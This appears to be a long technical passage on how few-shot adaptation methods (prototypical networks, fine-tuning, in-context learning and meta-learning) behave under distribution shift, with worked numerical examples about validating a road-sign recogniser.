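$$P(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_{j}e^{-\lVert f(x)-c_j\rVert^2}}$$

Both teams tested on Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters, each drawn by 20 people. The system sees one drawing of each of 20 new characters and has to name further drawings of them. Comparing raw pixels gets 26.7% right, a Siamese network 88.0%, a matching network 93.8% and a prototypical network 96.0%. Photographs are much harder. On miniImageNet, a collection of small colour photographs, Snell and colleagues' network chose correctly among five new classes 49.4% of the time with one example per class and 68.2% with five. These are old results from small networks, but the formulas have a property that matters to a verifier whatever network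 supplies $f$. Expanding the square gives

$$-\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2=-\lVert f(x)\rVert^2+2c_k\cdot f(x)-\lVert c_k\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels, and the remaining terms are linear in $f(x)$. Adaptation only sets one vector per class in a linear last layer, and the boundary between two classes lies halfway between their prototypes. A verifier can therefore calculate exactly how a change in the support set moves the boundary. It is harder to predict where the embedding will place a given picture.

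### One foggy example on a line

Suppose the embedding of each picture is a single number. Three pictures of stop signs lie at 1, 2 and 3, and three of yield signs at 7, 8 and 9. The prototypes are 2 and 8, so the boundary is at 5. A query at 5.5 is therefore classified as "yield", with a probability of $1/(1+e^{-6})\approx99.8\%$.

Suppose the photographer took the third stop picture in fog, and the fog moves it from 3 to 9. The stop prototype becomes $(1+2+9)/3=4$ and the boundary moves to 6. The same network now classifies the same query as "stop" with a probability of 98.2%. Both answers have high confidence, so a confidence threshold would not catch the problem.

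With the foggy picture as the only stop example, the stop prototype is 9 and the boundary is 8.5. This reverses the order of the two classes, so the recogniser now labels everything above 8.5 "stop" and everything below it "yield". It will classify an ordinary stop sign at 2 as a yield sign and assign that label a probability above 99.999%.

If a class has $k$ support examples and one of them moves by $\delta$, the prototype moves by $\delta/k$ and the midpoint by $\delta/(2k)$. The fog moved one example by 6, which moves the midpoint by 3 with one support example, by 1 with three and by 0.6 with five. Adding examples reduces the error but doesn't cap it, because $\delta$ can be as large as the embedding allows. Using the median instead of the mean would keep the stop prototype at 2 in the three-example case, but with one or two examples per class the median is the same as the mean.

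Fog is an accident, but a wrong label or a deliberately altered picture works in the same way, so corrupted support examples can steer the result. In ordinary training, one bad picture among a hundred thousand rarely matters much. Here it can reverse two classes, which makes the support set a safety-relevant part of the system, and engineers should control it as they control code. They need to know who took each picture and under what conditions, have a second person check the labels, and repeat the tests when anyone swaps a picture. (Certificates that limit the effect of a few bad examples come later.)

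### How much accuracy depends on the draw

Published accuracies are usually averages over hundreds of small tasks, which hides how much accuracy varies between support sets. The error bars allow a rough estimate of this spread. Snell and colleagues report one-example accuracy on miniImageNet as $49.42\%\pm0.78$, a 95% confidence interval over 600 tasks. The standard deviation between single tasks is then about $0.78\times\sqrt{600}/1.96\approx9.7$ points. Each task had only 75 queries, so chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 5.8 points. Removing this leaves $\sqrt{9.7^2-5.8^2}\approx8$ points. The same calculation for their five-example result leaves about 6 points.

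So a task two standard deviations below the average would have an accuracy of roughly 33%, compared with the headline figure of 49%. The 8-point standard deviation reflects the choice of classes as well as the support set, since each task had different classes and some are harder to tell apart. A validator should therefore keep the classes fixed, redraw only the support set many times, and look at the worst results as well as the mean. This takes a pool of labelled pictures much larger than the support set.

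Snell and colleagues found that it is usually best to train a prototypical network with the same number of examples per class that it will get in use, so a recogniser trained for five pictures should not be assumed to work as well with one. In some designs, shuffling the same five pictures may also change the answer, which gives the validator another thing to vary. Vinyals and colleagues extended their network to read the support set as a sequence, which raised accuracy on miniImageNet by around two points, but Snell and colleagues object that the order is arbitrary.

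### Clear examples and foggy queries

In the foggy example on the line, the support set was bad and the queries were ordinary. A car maker is more likely to have the opposite problem, with good pictures of the new sign taken on a clear day and queries that arrive in all weathers. *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation* (Bennequin, Bouvier and colleagues, 2021) named this problem "support-query shift" and introduced three test sets for it. Two use everyday photographs, with one artificial corruption, such as noise, on the support images and a different one, such as changed contrast, on the queries. The third uses handwriting, with one person writing the support examples and another the queries. Neither the test classes nor the test conditions appeared in training.

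The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Transported prototypes" is the team's own method.

| Method | Small photos, 1 example | Small photos, 5 | Larger photos, 1 | Larger photos, 5 | Handwriting, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 30.0 | 42.8 | 36.4 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Transported prototypes | 34.0 | 49.7 | 40.5 | 59.9 | 93.6 |
| Transported prototypes, same condition for support and queries | 85.7 | 88.5 | 64.3 | 75.2 | 99.7 |

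In the bottom row, the support and query images share the same corruption, which is still new to the network. Almost all of the difficulty with the small photographs came from the mismatch between support and queries. On both sets of photographs, one example from the right condition gave better results than five from the wrong one (85.7% against 49.7%, and 64.3% against 59.9%). If this carries over to road signs, a maker limited to five pictures should spread them over the weather the car will meet, or keep a separate support set for fog, which works only if the car can tell when it is in fog.

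Bennequin and colleagues acknowledge that one could collect a new support set whenever conditions change, but a person would then have to choose and label the pictures. Their method uses a batch of unlabelled queries instead. It calculates how to move the support examples, as a group, onto the queries with the least total movement (optimal transport), then computes the prototypes from the moved examples.

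Suppose the stop examples are again at 1, 2 and 3 on the line and the yield examples at 7, 8 and 9, but fog has moved all the queries up by 4. The stop queries are now at 5, 6 and 7, and the yield queries at 11, 12 and 13. The old boundary at 5 mislabels the stop queries at 6 and 7 as yield. Optimal transport pairs the examples with the queries in order, 1 with 5, 2 with 6 and so on. This moves the prototypes to 6 and 12 and the boundary to 9, so every query gets the right label.

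This depends on the mix of signs in the batch. Suppose the next six queries are five stop signs, at 4, 5, 6, 8 and 8, and one yield sign at 11. Pairing in order moves the three yield examples to 8, 8 and 11, although the two queries at 8 are stop signs. The prototypes are now 5 and 9, so the boundary is 7 and the recogniser classifies both stop signs at 8 as yield signs. A boundary at 9 would have got all six right. Bennequin and colleagues state the assumption that transport preserves labels. Their test batches always contained equal numbers of each class, which favours this assumption, but the signs on a real road are not balanced in this way.

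Because the prototypes depend on the whole batch, the recogniser is also harder to verify. The same picture of a sign can get a different label depending on what else the car saw that minute, so a test result for a single image no longer shows what the recogniser will do with that image. Other batch-dependent steps in a network can raise or lower accuracy a lot. One method that spreads labels from support examples to nearby queries scored 86.4% on the handwriting when it normalised its internal signals over the query batch, and 31.3% when it did not.

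### Images of a new kind

Support examples and queries may match each other and still be unlike anything in the embedding's training data. Vinyals and colleagues warn that their method will stop working when the new tasks are far enough from the training tasks. They tested a mild shift by giving their Omniglot-trained network one example of each of the ten MNIST digits. Both datasets are black-and-white handwriting, but the network's accuracy was 72% on MNIST, compared with 93.8% on Omniglot with twenty classes to choose from.

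In *Invariant Meta Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Jiang, Xin and colleagues (2023) compared several methods on three larger sets of photographs: miniImageNet, a collection of bird species, and a collection of scenes. All the networks had the same four layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent with five classes and five examples of each, and each pair of columns uses the same test images. A relation network is a comparison method that learns its distance function instead of using a fixed one.

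| Method | Birds, trained on birds | Birds, trained on miniImageNet | Scenes, trained on scenes | Scenes, trained on miniImageNet | miniImageNet, trained on it | miniImageNet, trained on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching network | 62.2 | 47.6 | 62.6 | 53.2 | 56.3 | 32.9 |
| Prototypical network | 57.8 | 54.4 | 67.3 | 66.2 | 65.6 | 38.7 |
| Relation network | 64.7 | 50.6 | 72.2 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 38.0 |

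How much performance drops depends heavily on the direction of the change. A prototypical network trained on the varied photographs of miniImageNet loses 3 points on birds and 1 on scenes, but one trained only on birds loses 27 points on miniImageNet. A buyer who tests within one dataset could also pick the wrong method. Of the three methods, the prototypical network is the worst on birds when all three are trained on birds, but the best when none of them are.

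It is less clear whether these specialised methods transfer better than plain ones. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared them by training on miniImageNet and testing on birds. According to Bennequin and colleagues, it showed that advanced few-shot algorithms handle a change of domain no better than more naive approaches, such as training an ordinary classifier and fitting a new last layer to the support set. Jiang and colleagues did find an advantage. After training on miniImageNet, prototypes scored 54.4% on birds, compared with 40.5% for the better of their plain baselines. But I doubt that they trained those baselines well. The simplest one scored only 32.1% on miniImageNet itself, where guessing gets 20%, whereas Snell and colleagues list 49.8% for plain nearest-neighbour matching on an ordinary classifier's features.

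Triantafillou and colleagues built Meta-Dataset, a benchmark that combines many datasets, to make few-shot tests less artificial. De Angeli's master's thesis, *Structured Meta-Learning for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (2020), draws on their criticisms of earlier benchmarks. Those benchmarks measured generalisation only within one dataset, and every task had the same number of classes and examples. In practice these numbers vary, and the classes are often unbalanced.

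De Angeli's benchmark uses Omniglot characters under different corruptions. The training conditions included clean images, fog and dotted lines, while the test conditions included changed brightness, noise and zigzag strokes. He tried many ways of extending an existing few-shot method to use the several training conditions, but most did not raise accuracy. Supplying information about the condition during classification lowered it significantly. Training on fog is reasonable, but it is weak evidence that the model will cope with conditions it was not trained on.

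### What fine-tuning does to robustness

If the embedding puts stop and yield signs in the same place, no choice of prototypes can separate them, and the engineers have to change some of the network's weights. Five pictures are very little data for a network with millions of weights. Vinyals and colleagues tried fine-tuning on the support set alone and reported massive overfitting. Even so, with five examples per character, fine-tuning raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy on Omniglot from 95.0% to 98.4%, though it slightly lowered a matching network's accuracy, from 98.9% to 98.7%.

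In those tests, the fine-tuning images and the queries came from the same conditions. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that starts out robust stays robust after fine-tuning on limited data. They fine-tuned on images from one set of conditions and tested on images from another, using no data from the second set in training. The tasks were ImageNet, with the same five shifted versions as in the previous section; iWildCam, with 182 animal species and new camera locations; and Camelyon, with tumour detection in tissue images from a new hospital. On ImageNet they used 1, 5 or about 13 images per class, but on Camelyon even the smallest set had 1,500 per class.

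The mildest form of fine-tuning keeps the embedding fixed and trains only a new last layer, the "head". Even this can greatly reduce robustness. CLIP scored an average of 57.4% on the shifted versions of ImageNet without any labelled images, and 27.5% with a newly trained head (averaged over the three sizes of training set). Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet also fell, from 67.9% to 50.8%, so part of the drop comes from having too few images to fit 1,000 classes.

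However, the previous section showed that CLIP also got worse on sketches with a head trained on all of ImageNet, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole reason. A likely explanation is that a trained head can use anything that separates the classes in ImageNet's photographs, including backgrounds that are absent from a drawing, whereas the class names fix each class's direction in the embedding without using those photographs.

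Changing the embedding adds another problem, which Kumar and colleagues named in the title of a 2022 paper, *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. A toy model shows how it can happen. Let $x_1$ be the strength of a stop sign's signal in daylight and $x_2$ its strength in fog. The pretrained network combines them into one feature, and a head with weight $v$ turns the feature into an output:

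$$\text{output}=v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2),\qquad b_1=b_2=1$$

The right output for a stop sign is 1 in either condition, so $v=1$ would be perfect. The engineers start with an untrained head, $v=0$, and train all three weights in small steps, using only daylight pictures ($x_1=1$, $x_2=0$). Training on the squared error increases $v$ and $b_1$ together and keeps $b_1^2-v^2$ equal to 1. It ends when $vb_1=1$, which gives $b_1\approx1.27$ and $v\approx0.79$. $b_2$ has not changed, because $x_2$ was always zero. The output is now 1 in daylight but 0.79 in fog, an error that no daylight test could reveal.

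Training only the head would have given $v=1$ and the right output in both conditions. In LP-FT, the remedy Kumar and colleagues propose, engineers therefore train the head alone before training the whole network. In the toy model, the first stage leaves no error, so the second stage doesn't change the features. The features still change with real data because some error remains.

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a different remedy, WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original zero-shot model, $\theta_0$, with those of the fine-tuned model, $\theta_1$:

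$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

Usually $\alpha=0.5$. A related technique, the model soup, averages several models that engineers fine-tuned with different settings.

On the shifted versions of ImageNet, CLIP scores 57.4% with no labelled images. With one training image per class, it scores about 23% after LP-FT and 58% after WiSE-FT. With about 13 per class, it scores 45% and 58%. The weight averaging in WiSE-FT kept the robustness CLIP already had, and the labelled images added about one point.

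The other two tasks are more informative, because zero-shot CLIP is bad at them. It gets 16.8% on animals at new camera locations and 51.6% on tissue from a new hospital, where guessing would get 50%. The table shows CLIP's percentage accuracy under shift after each kind of fine-tuning, averaged over two runs.

| Task and training images | LP-FT | WiSE-FT | Model soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, 1,370 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 16.8 |
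| Animals, 12,973 | 23.9 | 31.6 | 22.7 |
| Animals, 25,931 | 29.8 | 35.4 | 25.1 |
| Animals, 129,809 (all) | 33.9 | 44.9 | 35.1 |
| Tissue, 3,000 | 80.8 | 88.9 | 76.2 |
| Tissue, 15,000 | 76.8 | 86.8 | 78.7 |
| Tissue, 30,000 | 71.0 | 87.8 | 81.0 |
| Tissue, 302,436 (all) | 87.7 | 94.4 | 89.6 |

WiSE-FT does best in every row, but the tissue results do not support Singh and colleagues' conclusion that averaging weights is promising. For this task they chose $\alpha$ by accuracy on images from the original hospitals, and the best value was 1, which means using the fine-tuned model without averaging. With $\alpha=0.5$, accuracy at the new hospital would have been 60.0% instead of 87.7%, averaged over the three smaller training sets. The remaining difference from LP-FT is that WiSE-FT starts from a head built from the class names instead of a random one. This may also explain some of WiSE-FT's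 lead on animals, where the team did average the weights.

Tests under the original conditions predicted these differences poorly. With 12,973 animal images, LP-FT scored 32.6% at the original cameras and 23.9% at new ones, while WiSE-FT scored 31.8% and 31.6%. Repeating the same procedure could also give a different result. In the two LP-FT runs on 3,000 tissue images, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.7 points at the original hospitals and 6.6 points at the new one.

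Results with plenty of data also did not carry over to little data. Singh and colleagues applied the remedies to a second network, which had been trained on ImageNet images without labels. On tissue from the new hospital, a model soup beat standard training of that network by 11.7 points when all 302,436 images were used, but trailed it by 1.9 points with 15,000. A developer who wants to claim that a model stays robust after fine-tuning on five images therefore has to test it after fine-tuning on many different sets of five.

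## In-context learning: examples given in the input

In-context learning keeps the weights fixed and puts labelled examples before the query in the model's input, which is called the *prompt*. Given a few French words with their English translations and then the word "chien", a language model will usually answer "dog". A model that accepts pictures can take labelled examples of road signs in the same way. Keeping the weights fixed avoids the damage that fine-tuning can do, but the output still depends on the examples, so a validator needs to know how the network uses them.

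### How fixed weights give changing answers

Most of these models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention, which forms weighted averages of the information in the input. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analyse a version with a single layer. Its prediction for a query $x$ is an average of the labels $y_i$ in the prompt:

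$$\hat y=\sum_i a_i\,y_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{x_i^\top Qx}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top Qx}}$$

The matrix $Q$ is learned during training and then stays fixed, while the examples and the query come from the prompt. An example gets a large share $a_i$ if it matches the query well under $Q$, much as in a matching network.

Suppose an example showing the same sign as the query scores 4 and any other example scores 0. With two examples, the matching one gets a share of $e^4/(e^4+1)\approx0.98$. A British prompt labels a 50 sign 80 km/h and a 30 sign 48 km/h. If the query is another 50 sign, the output is $0.98\times80+0.02\times48\approx79$ km/h. A French prompt labels the same two signs 50 and 30 km/h, and with the same $Q$, the output for the same query is about 50 km/h.

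A full transformer stacks many such layers with other processing in between, so it can compute much more than a weighted vote. Researchers disagree about what it actually computes.

### Two explanations

Xie and colleagues proposed that the network performs Bayesian inference over the tasks in its training data. If $D$ is the set of examples in the prompt and $t$ is a task, the prediction is

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_t p(y\mid x,t)\,p(t\mid D),\qquad p(t\mid D)\propto p(t)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,t)$$

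The model weights each training task's prediction by how common the task was in training and how well it fits the examples. On this account, the examples only help the model identify a task it was trained on, so it cannot learn a new one.

The rival account is that the network runs a general learning algorithm on the examples and can therefore fit an unfamiliar task. A simple example is least squares, which finds the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs by hand attention weights that compute the least-squares answer for a simple regression task. This proves that a transformer can implement the algorithm, but training may not find those weights. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reviews evidence that trained transformers imitate step-by-step methods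 such as gradient descent, but expresses doubt that findings from simplified models carry over to standard ones.

The two accounts overlap. Ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls its estimates towards zero, gives the same answers as Bayesian averaging over all possible lines with normally distributed slopes. Both accounts therefore predict the same behaviour for a model trained on an unlimited variety of lines, but their predictions differ when the variety of training tasks is limited.

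### When the true task is missing

Suppose the training data contained only lines through the origin with slope 1 or 2, equally often, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. In use the true slope is 5, and the prompt contains one example, $x=1$ and $y=5$. This point lies 4 above the first line and 3 above the second, so Bayesian averaging gives slope 2 a probability of

$$p(t=2\mid D)=\frac{e^{-3^2/2}}{e^{-3^2/2}+e^{-4^2/2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-3.5}}\approx0.97$$

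The prediction at $x=1$ is 1.97, although the example's value there is 5. A second identical example raises the probability of slope 2 to 99.9%, and a third raises it to 99.997%. More examples therefore make the model more confident in a prediction that is still wrong by about 3. Ridge regression, with a standard normal prior on the slope, would estimate 2.5 after one such example and about 4.5 after ten.

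The high probability is misleading because slope 2 was compared only with slope 1. Slope 2 misses every example by three standard deviations. If it were correct, a miss at least that large should occur by chance in only about one example in 370. Engineers could detect the poor fit by withholding each example in turn, predicting its label from the others and comparing the prediction with the actual label.

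Even very rare training on the right task would help in principle. If slope 5 had a prior probability of one in a million, its posterior probability would reach 59% after three of these examples and 99% after four. However, a real network may not learn such small probabilities accurately.

### How many training tasks are enough?

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer from scratch on linear functions of 20 inputs, using a new random function for each prompt. They class this as meta-learning. On new functions, the model's squared error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The model was not simply retrieving the closest training function, because picking the best of the 32 million functions in its training data for each new task would still leave an error of about 0.2.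 A model trained on only 10,000 functions did similarly well, although the best of those would leave an error of about 0.5. The next section covers in-context system identification, a related use in control.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) compared trained transformers with the Bayesian average over the training tasks and with ridge regression. They varied the number of training tasks, each a linear function of eight inputs. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers closely matched the Bayesian average, so they did well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, the transformers moved closer to ridge regression, and they matched it on new tasks at about 32,768 training tasks.

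They also found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training on the same tasks made the model more like the Bayesian average. Above it, more training made the model more like ridge regression, even though the Bayesian average would have achieved a lower training loss. A lower training loss therefore doesn't show that a model will learn new tasks better. The threshold was lower for a smaller network and rose roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, so 32,768 tasks is not a general threshold. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to count the tasks in a language model's training text.

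The evidence favours the Bayesian account when there are few training tasks and the learning-algorithm account when there are many. But in both studies the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. A task outside that distribution, such as a slope of 5 after training on slopes of 1 and 2, is a harder test.

### Tasks outside the training range

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on mixtures of function families. A model trained on straight lines and cosine waves predicted well when the examples came from either family. Its predictions were erratic when the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, with both contributing substantially, because it had not learned to combine the two.

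The same team trained models on a billion prompts using waves whose frequency averaged 1. Only about 100 of those prompts had frequencies outside the range from 0.01 to 5. The models handled fairly rare frequencies but broke down as the frequencies became rarer, so 100 examples were evidently not enough. In practice, a model might do no better on a one-in-a-million slope than on one absent from its training data.

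Training on one family of functions can still help a model learn another. Garg and colleagues found that a transformer trained on small neural networks could also learn linear functions from examples, though it needed more examples than least squares. The transformer's error was 0.34 with 20 examples and 0.01 with 100. But Yadlowsky and colleagues found that a model trained only on linear functions with two non-zero coefficients did poorly when all 20 coefficients were non-zero.

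*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest positive result. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, which defines a linear function. The researchers trained a transformer only on directions within a certain angle of a central one, then tested it on all directions. When this angle was below about 120°, the transformer did well only inside the training range. Above 120°, it did about equally well everywhere, including on directions almost opposite the centre. A Bayesian average over the training range could not do this, because its estimate always stays inside that range. The threshold stayed the same when they changed the number of layers or dimensions, and similar transitions appeared in classification and with nonlinear functions.

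This is extrapolation, because the farthest test tasks were 55° from the nearest training task. However, an angle of 120° covers about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions, so the models filled a small gap in a very broad training set. When Goddard and colleagues added noise to the labels, the transition moved to about 135°, which covers 99%. A maker would struggle to show that its training data cover 94% of all possible driving tasks. Goddard and colleagues also report that models handled functions with smaller coefficients than any in training, but this result does not cover a slope of 5, which is larger than the training slopes. They cite Hill and colleagues (2025), who found that transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all the training tasks.

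*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that including more extreme tasks in training helps a model select the right task under distribution shift, but makes it generalise worse when training data are limited. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) derive an upper limit on in-context learning error that depends on the quality of the examples, the model's general ability to learn from examples, and the degree of shift. They measure example quality along paths from the test prompt to the training data, which buyers of commercial models usually cannot inspect.

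### Inputs outside the training range

Least squares recovers a noiseless line from enough examples wherever the inputs lie. If a network had really learned least squares, shifting the inputs should not reduce its accuracy.

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, trained transformers on linear functions of ten inputs, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then tested the transformers with every mean moved to 2 or to 4. They call the shift to 2 mild, although it put typical inputs more than twice as far from the origin as in training. The transformers' accuracy declined gradually under this shift, but under the shift to 4 they no longer learned from the examples. The ranking of models under training conditions did not predict their ranking under shift.

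Garg and colleagues tested a change of scale by multiplying either the function's coefficients or the inputs by a constant, and measured the squared error with 40 examples.

| Multiplied by | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.0278 |
| Inputs | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.0006 | 0.043 | 0.58 |

Least squares would have zero error throughout. Tripling the coefficients and tripling the inputs both triple the outputs, but the error is 20 times larger when the inputs are tripled. The network had learned something close to least squares that works properly only for inputs of about the size it trained on. In this case, an engineer who knows the training scale can easily fix the problem by rescaling the inputs first.

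The model coped better with a mismatch between examples and query. When all the example inputs shared one pattern of positive and negative signs and the query usually had another, the error with 40 examples rose only to 0.004. With noisy labels, however, the model reproduced a known weakness of least squares. The error rises as the number of examples approaches the number of input variables, then falls again, so adding examples can temporarily make predictions worse.

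For the single-layer model, Deng and colleagues can calculate how a change in the inputs affects the error. A small shift leaves the error low. If the new inputs are at right angles to everything in training, $Q$ gives every example the same score, and the model does no better than random guessing. In the French prompt above, both signs would get a share of 0.5 and the output would be 40 km/h, a limit that neither example shows. New inputs that are different mixtures of the same underlying features can also cause this failure, so checking that the features are familiar does not rule it out.

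### Order, labels and format

Swapping two examples changes neither the Bayesian average nor the least-squares fit, but it often changes a language model's answer, so neither account describes language models exactly. *Order Matters* (2025) found that reordering a fixed set of examples changed accuracy about as much as choosing different examples. An order that worked well on one dataset rarely worked well on another. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) tried eight random orders on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and found that a very high proportion of questions were sensitive to order.

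Stronger models are less affected by the order of the worked examples on some tasks. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) found that reordering the examples rarely changed whether frontier models solved a mathematics problem, but could change the code they wrote. The effect of reordering tool descriptions, another part of the prompt, depended heavily on the difficulty of the test. On an easy set, none of 200 items changed in content over 1,200 trials. On a harder set with six orders, two models had flip rates of 52% and 55%.

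The largest recent accuracy gaps come from changing the order of items that a model processes together. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) placed items with different labels at chosen positions in the input. Accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements for every model tested, and by around 90 for Gemma 4 26B A4B and Llama 4 Maverick. These arrangements were chosen to reveal order effects, so random orders would probably give smaller gaps. But a car cannot control the order in which it passes road signs, so it could still encounter an unfavourable one.

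Five pictures of each of ten signs can be arranged in about $3\times10^{64}$ orders, so nobody can test them all. If one order in twenty gives bad results, a test of eight random orders will miss every bad one 66% of the time. Engineers can instead fix one order and test only that, or use a network that treats the examples as an unordered set. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz found such networks less accurate than transformers and more erratic under mild shift, whereas *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (2023) found the two about equally good with up to 50 examples, the longest prompt length used in training.

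*When Context Sticks* (2026) summarises earlier findings that replacing correct labels with random ones often lowers accuracy only modestly on classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples may help mainly by showing which answers are possible and what form they should take. That would be dangerous for a British recogniser in France, which has to learn a new meaning for a familiar sign from the labels alone. Larger models may do better. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz cite work by Wei and colleagues in which Google's PaLM-540B could override the usual meanings of labels but smaller models could not. A validator can test whether a model uses the labels by giving the same sign different labels in two prompts and checking that the output changes accordingly.

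*Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) lists the formatting of examples among the seemingly minor variations that affect results. Tong and colleagues found that sensitivity to the prompt's template varies with the number of examples, so a format that is safe with ten examples needs to be tested separately with two. Input length is another source of distribution shift, and a model that behaves safely with short inputs may not do so with long ones.

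### Frozen weights do not freeze the behaviour

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) writes in-context learning as

$$y\sim p(y\mid P,x;\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the weights, $P$ the examples in the prompt and $x$ the query. Fixing $\theta$ fixes only the base model. As with CLIP's list of class names, any edit to $P$, even a change of order, makes a new adapted model. A developer who promises not to change the weights after approval has therefore not promised that the system will keep behaving as it did in the tests.

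In-context learning has the advantage over fine-tuning that engineers can undo a bad adaptation at once by deleting the examples, which restores the base model exactly. To reproduce a fault, they need a record of both the full prompt and the version of the weights.

Ullrich and colleagues distinguish static systems from non-stationary and dynamic ones. A model with the same weights can be part of either kind of system, depending on whether the maker or the car supplies the examples. If the maker installs one tested prompt in every car, the mapping from camera image to answer stays the same until the next update. But if each car adds its own recent sign readings to the prompt, the mapping changes as the car drives, and a misread sign can become an example for the next prediction.

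## Meta-learning: training a model to adapt

Some of the earlier methods already included adaptation in training. Vinyals and colleagues drew small support sets and queries at every step, and Garg and colleagues gave their transformer a new function in every prompt. In meta-learning, the general form of this idea, engineers treat whole tasks as training examples and adjust the base model so that it does well after adapting. For a sign recogniser, a task could be a support set and some queries drawn from one country's signs.

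### MAML: learning where to start

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a widely used version called MAML. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the base model and $L_i(\theta)$ its loss on task $i$. The adaptation procedure is ordinary fine-tuning, in the simplest case a single gradient step of size $\alpha$:

$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

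Ordinary training would look for weights with a low average $L_i(\theta)$. MAML looks for weights with a low average loss after the step, which gives an objective with two levels:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i L_i(\theta_i')=\min_\theta\sum_i L_i\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
2. For each task, draw a few labelled examples and compute the gradient of the loss on them.
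3. Take the gradient step, which gives a temporary adapted model for that task.
4. Measure the loss of each adapted model on fresh examples from its task.
5. Change $\theta$ so that these losses go down, and discard the adapted models.

The fresh examples in step 4 matter because otherwise MAML would reward a start from which the model memorises its support set. Step 5 involves a gradient through a gradient, since changing $\theta$ also changes the step that the model takes from it:

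$$\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_i')=\big(I-\alpha\nabla^2L_i(\theta)\big)\,\nabla L_i(\theta_i')$$

The second derivatives need an extra pass through the network. Finn and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that leaves them out.

A model with a single weight shows how MAML differs from ordinary training. Task A has loss $(\theta+1)^2/2$, task B has loss $(\theta-1)^2$, and the step size is $\alpha=0.5$. Ordinary training on both tasks gives $\theta=1/3$. One step from there solves task B exactly but leaves a loss of 0.22 on task A. MAML learns the starting point $\theta=-1$, which already solves task A. One step from there still solves task B, because its steeper loss makes the step longer. Before adaptation, however, the MAML model is worse overall, with a loss of 4 on task B compared with 0.44 for ordinary training.

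MAML works with any model that learns by gradient descent, including models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). In reinforcement learning, the support set consists of trial runs in the new environment, and every further gradient step needs new runs with the updated behaviour. A robot that adapts this way therefore has to act in the new conditions before it has adapted to them.

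### Conditional neural processes: reading the examples

Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, train for adaptation without any gradient steps in use. Suppose a car has to predict its stopping distance $y$ from its speed $x$ on an unfamiliar road surface, after braking there a few times. One network, the encoder $h$, turns each observed pair into a vector. The model averages these vectors, and a second network, the decoder, uses the average $r$ to predict a mean and a standard deviation for any new speed:

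$$r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(x_i,y_i),\qquad p(y\mid x,C)=\mathcal N\big(\mu(x,r),\,\sigma(x,r)^2\big)$$

Here $C$ is the *context set*, another name for the support set. During training, the team draws a function (in this example, a road surface), reveals a random number of its points to the model, and scores the probability the model assigns to all the points, both revealed and hidden.

Averaging ignores order, so shuffling the examples cannot change the answer, whereas it can with the language models in the previous section. A new observation only requires updating the average. The amount of computation grows with the number of observations plus the number of predictions. For a Gaussian process, the standard Bayesian method for the same problem, it grows with the cube of that sum.

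Garnelo and colleagues tested the method on curves drawn from a Gaussian process. With 5 or 50 observed points, its predictions were close to those of a Gaussian process with the correct settings, though less smooth. They also trained a model to complete pictures of handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given only one black pixel at the edge, it predicted the average of all the digits. That is reasonable for a digit, but the model would make the same prediction from a black edge pixel in a picture of a road sign, because the input is the same.

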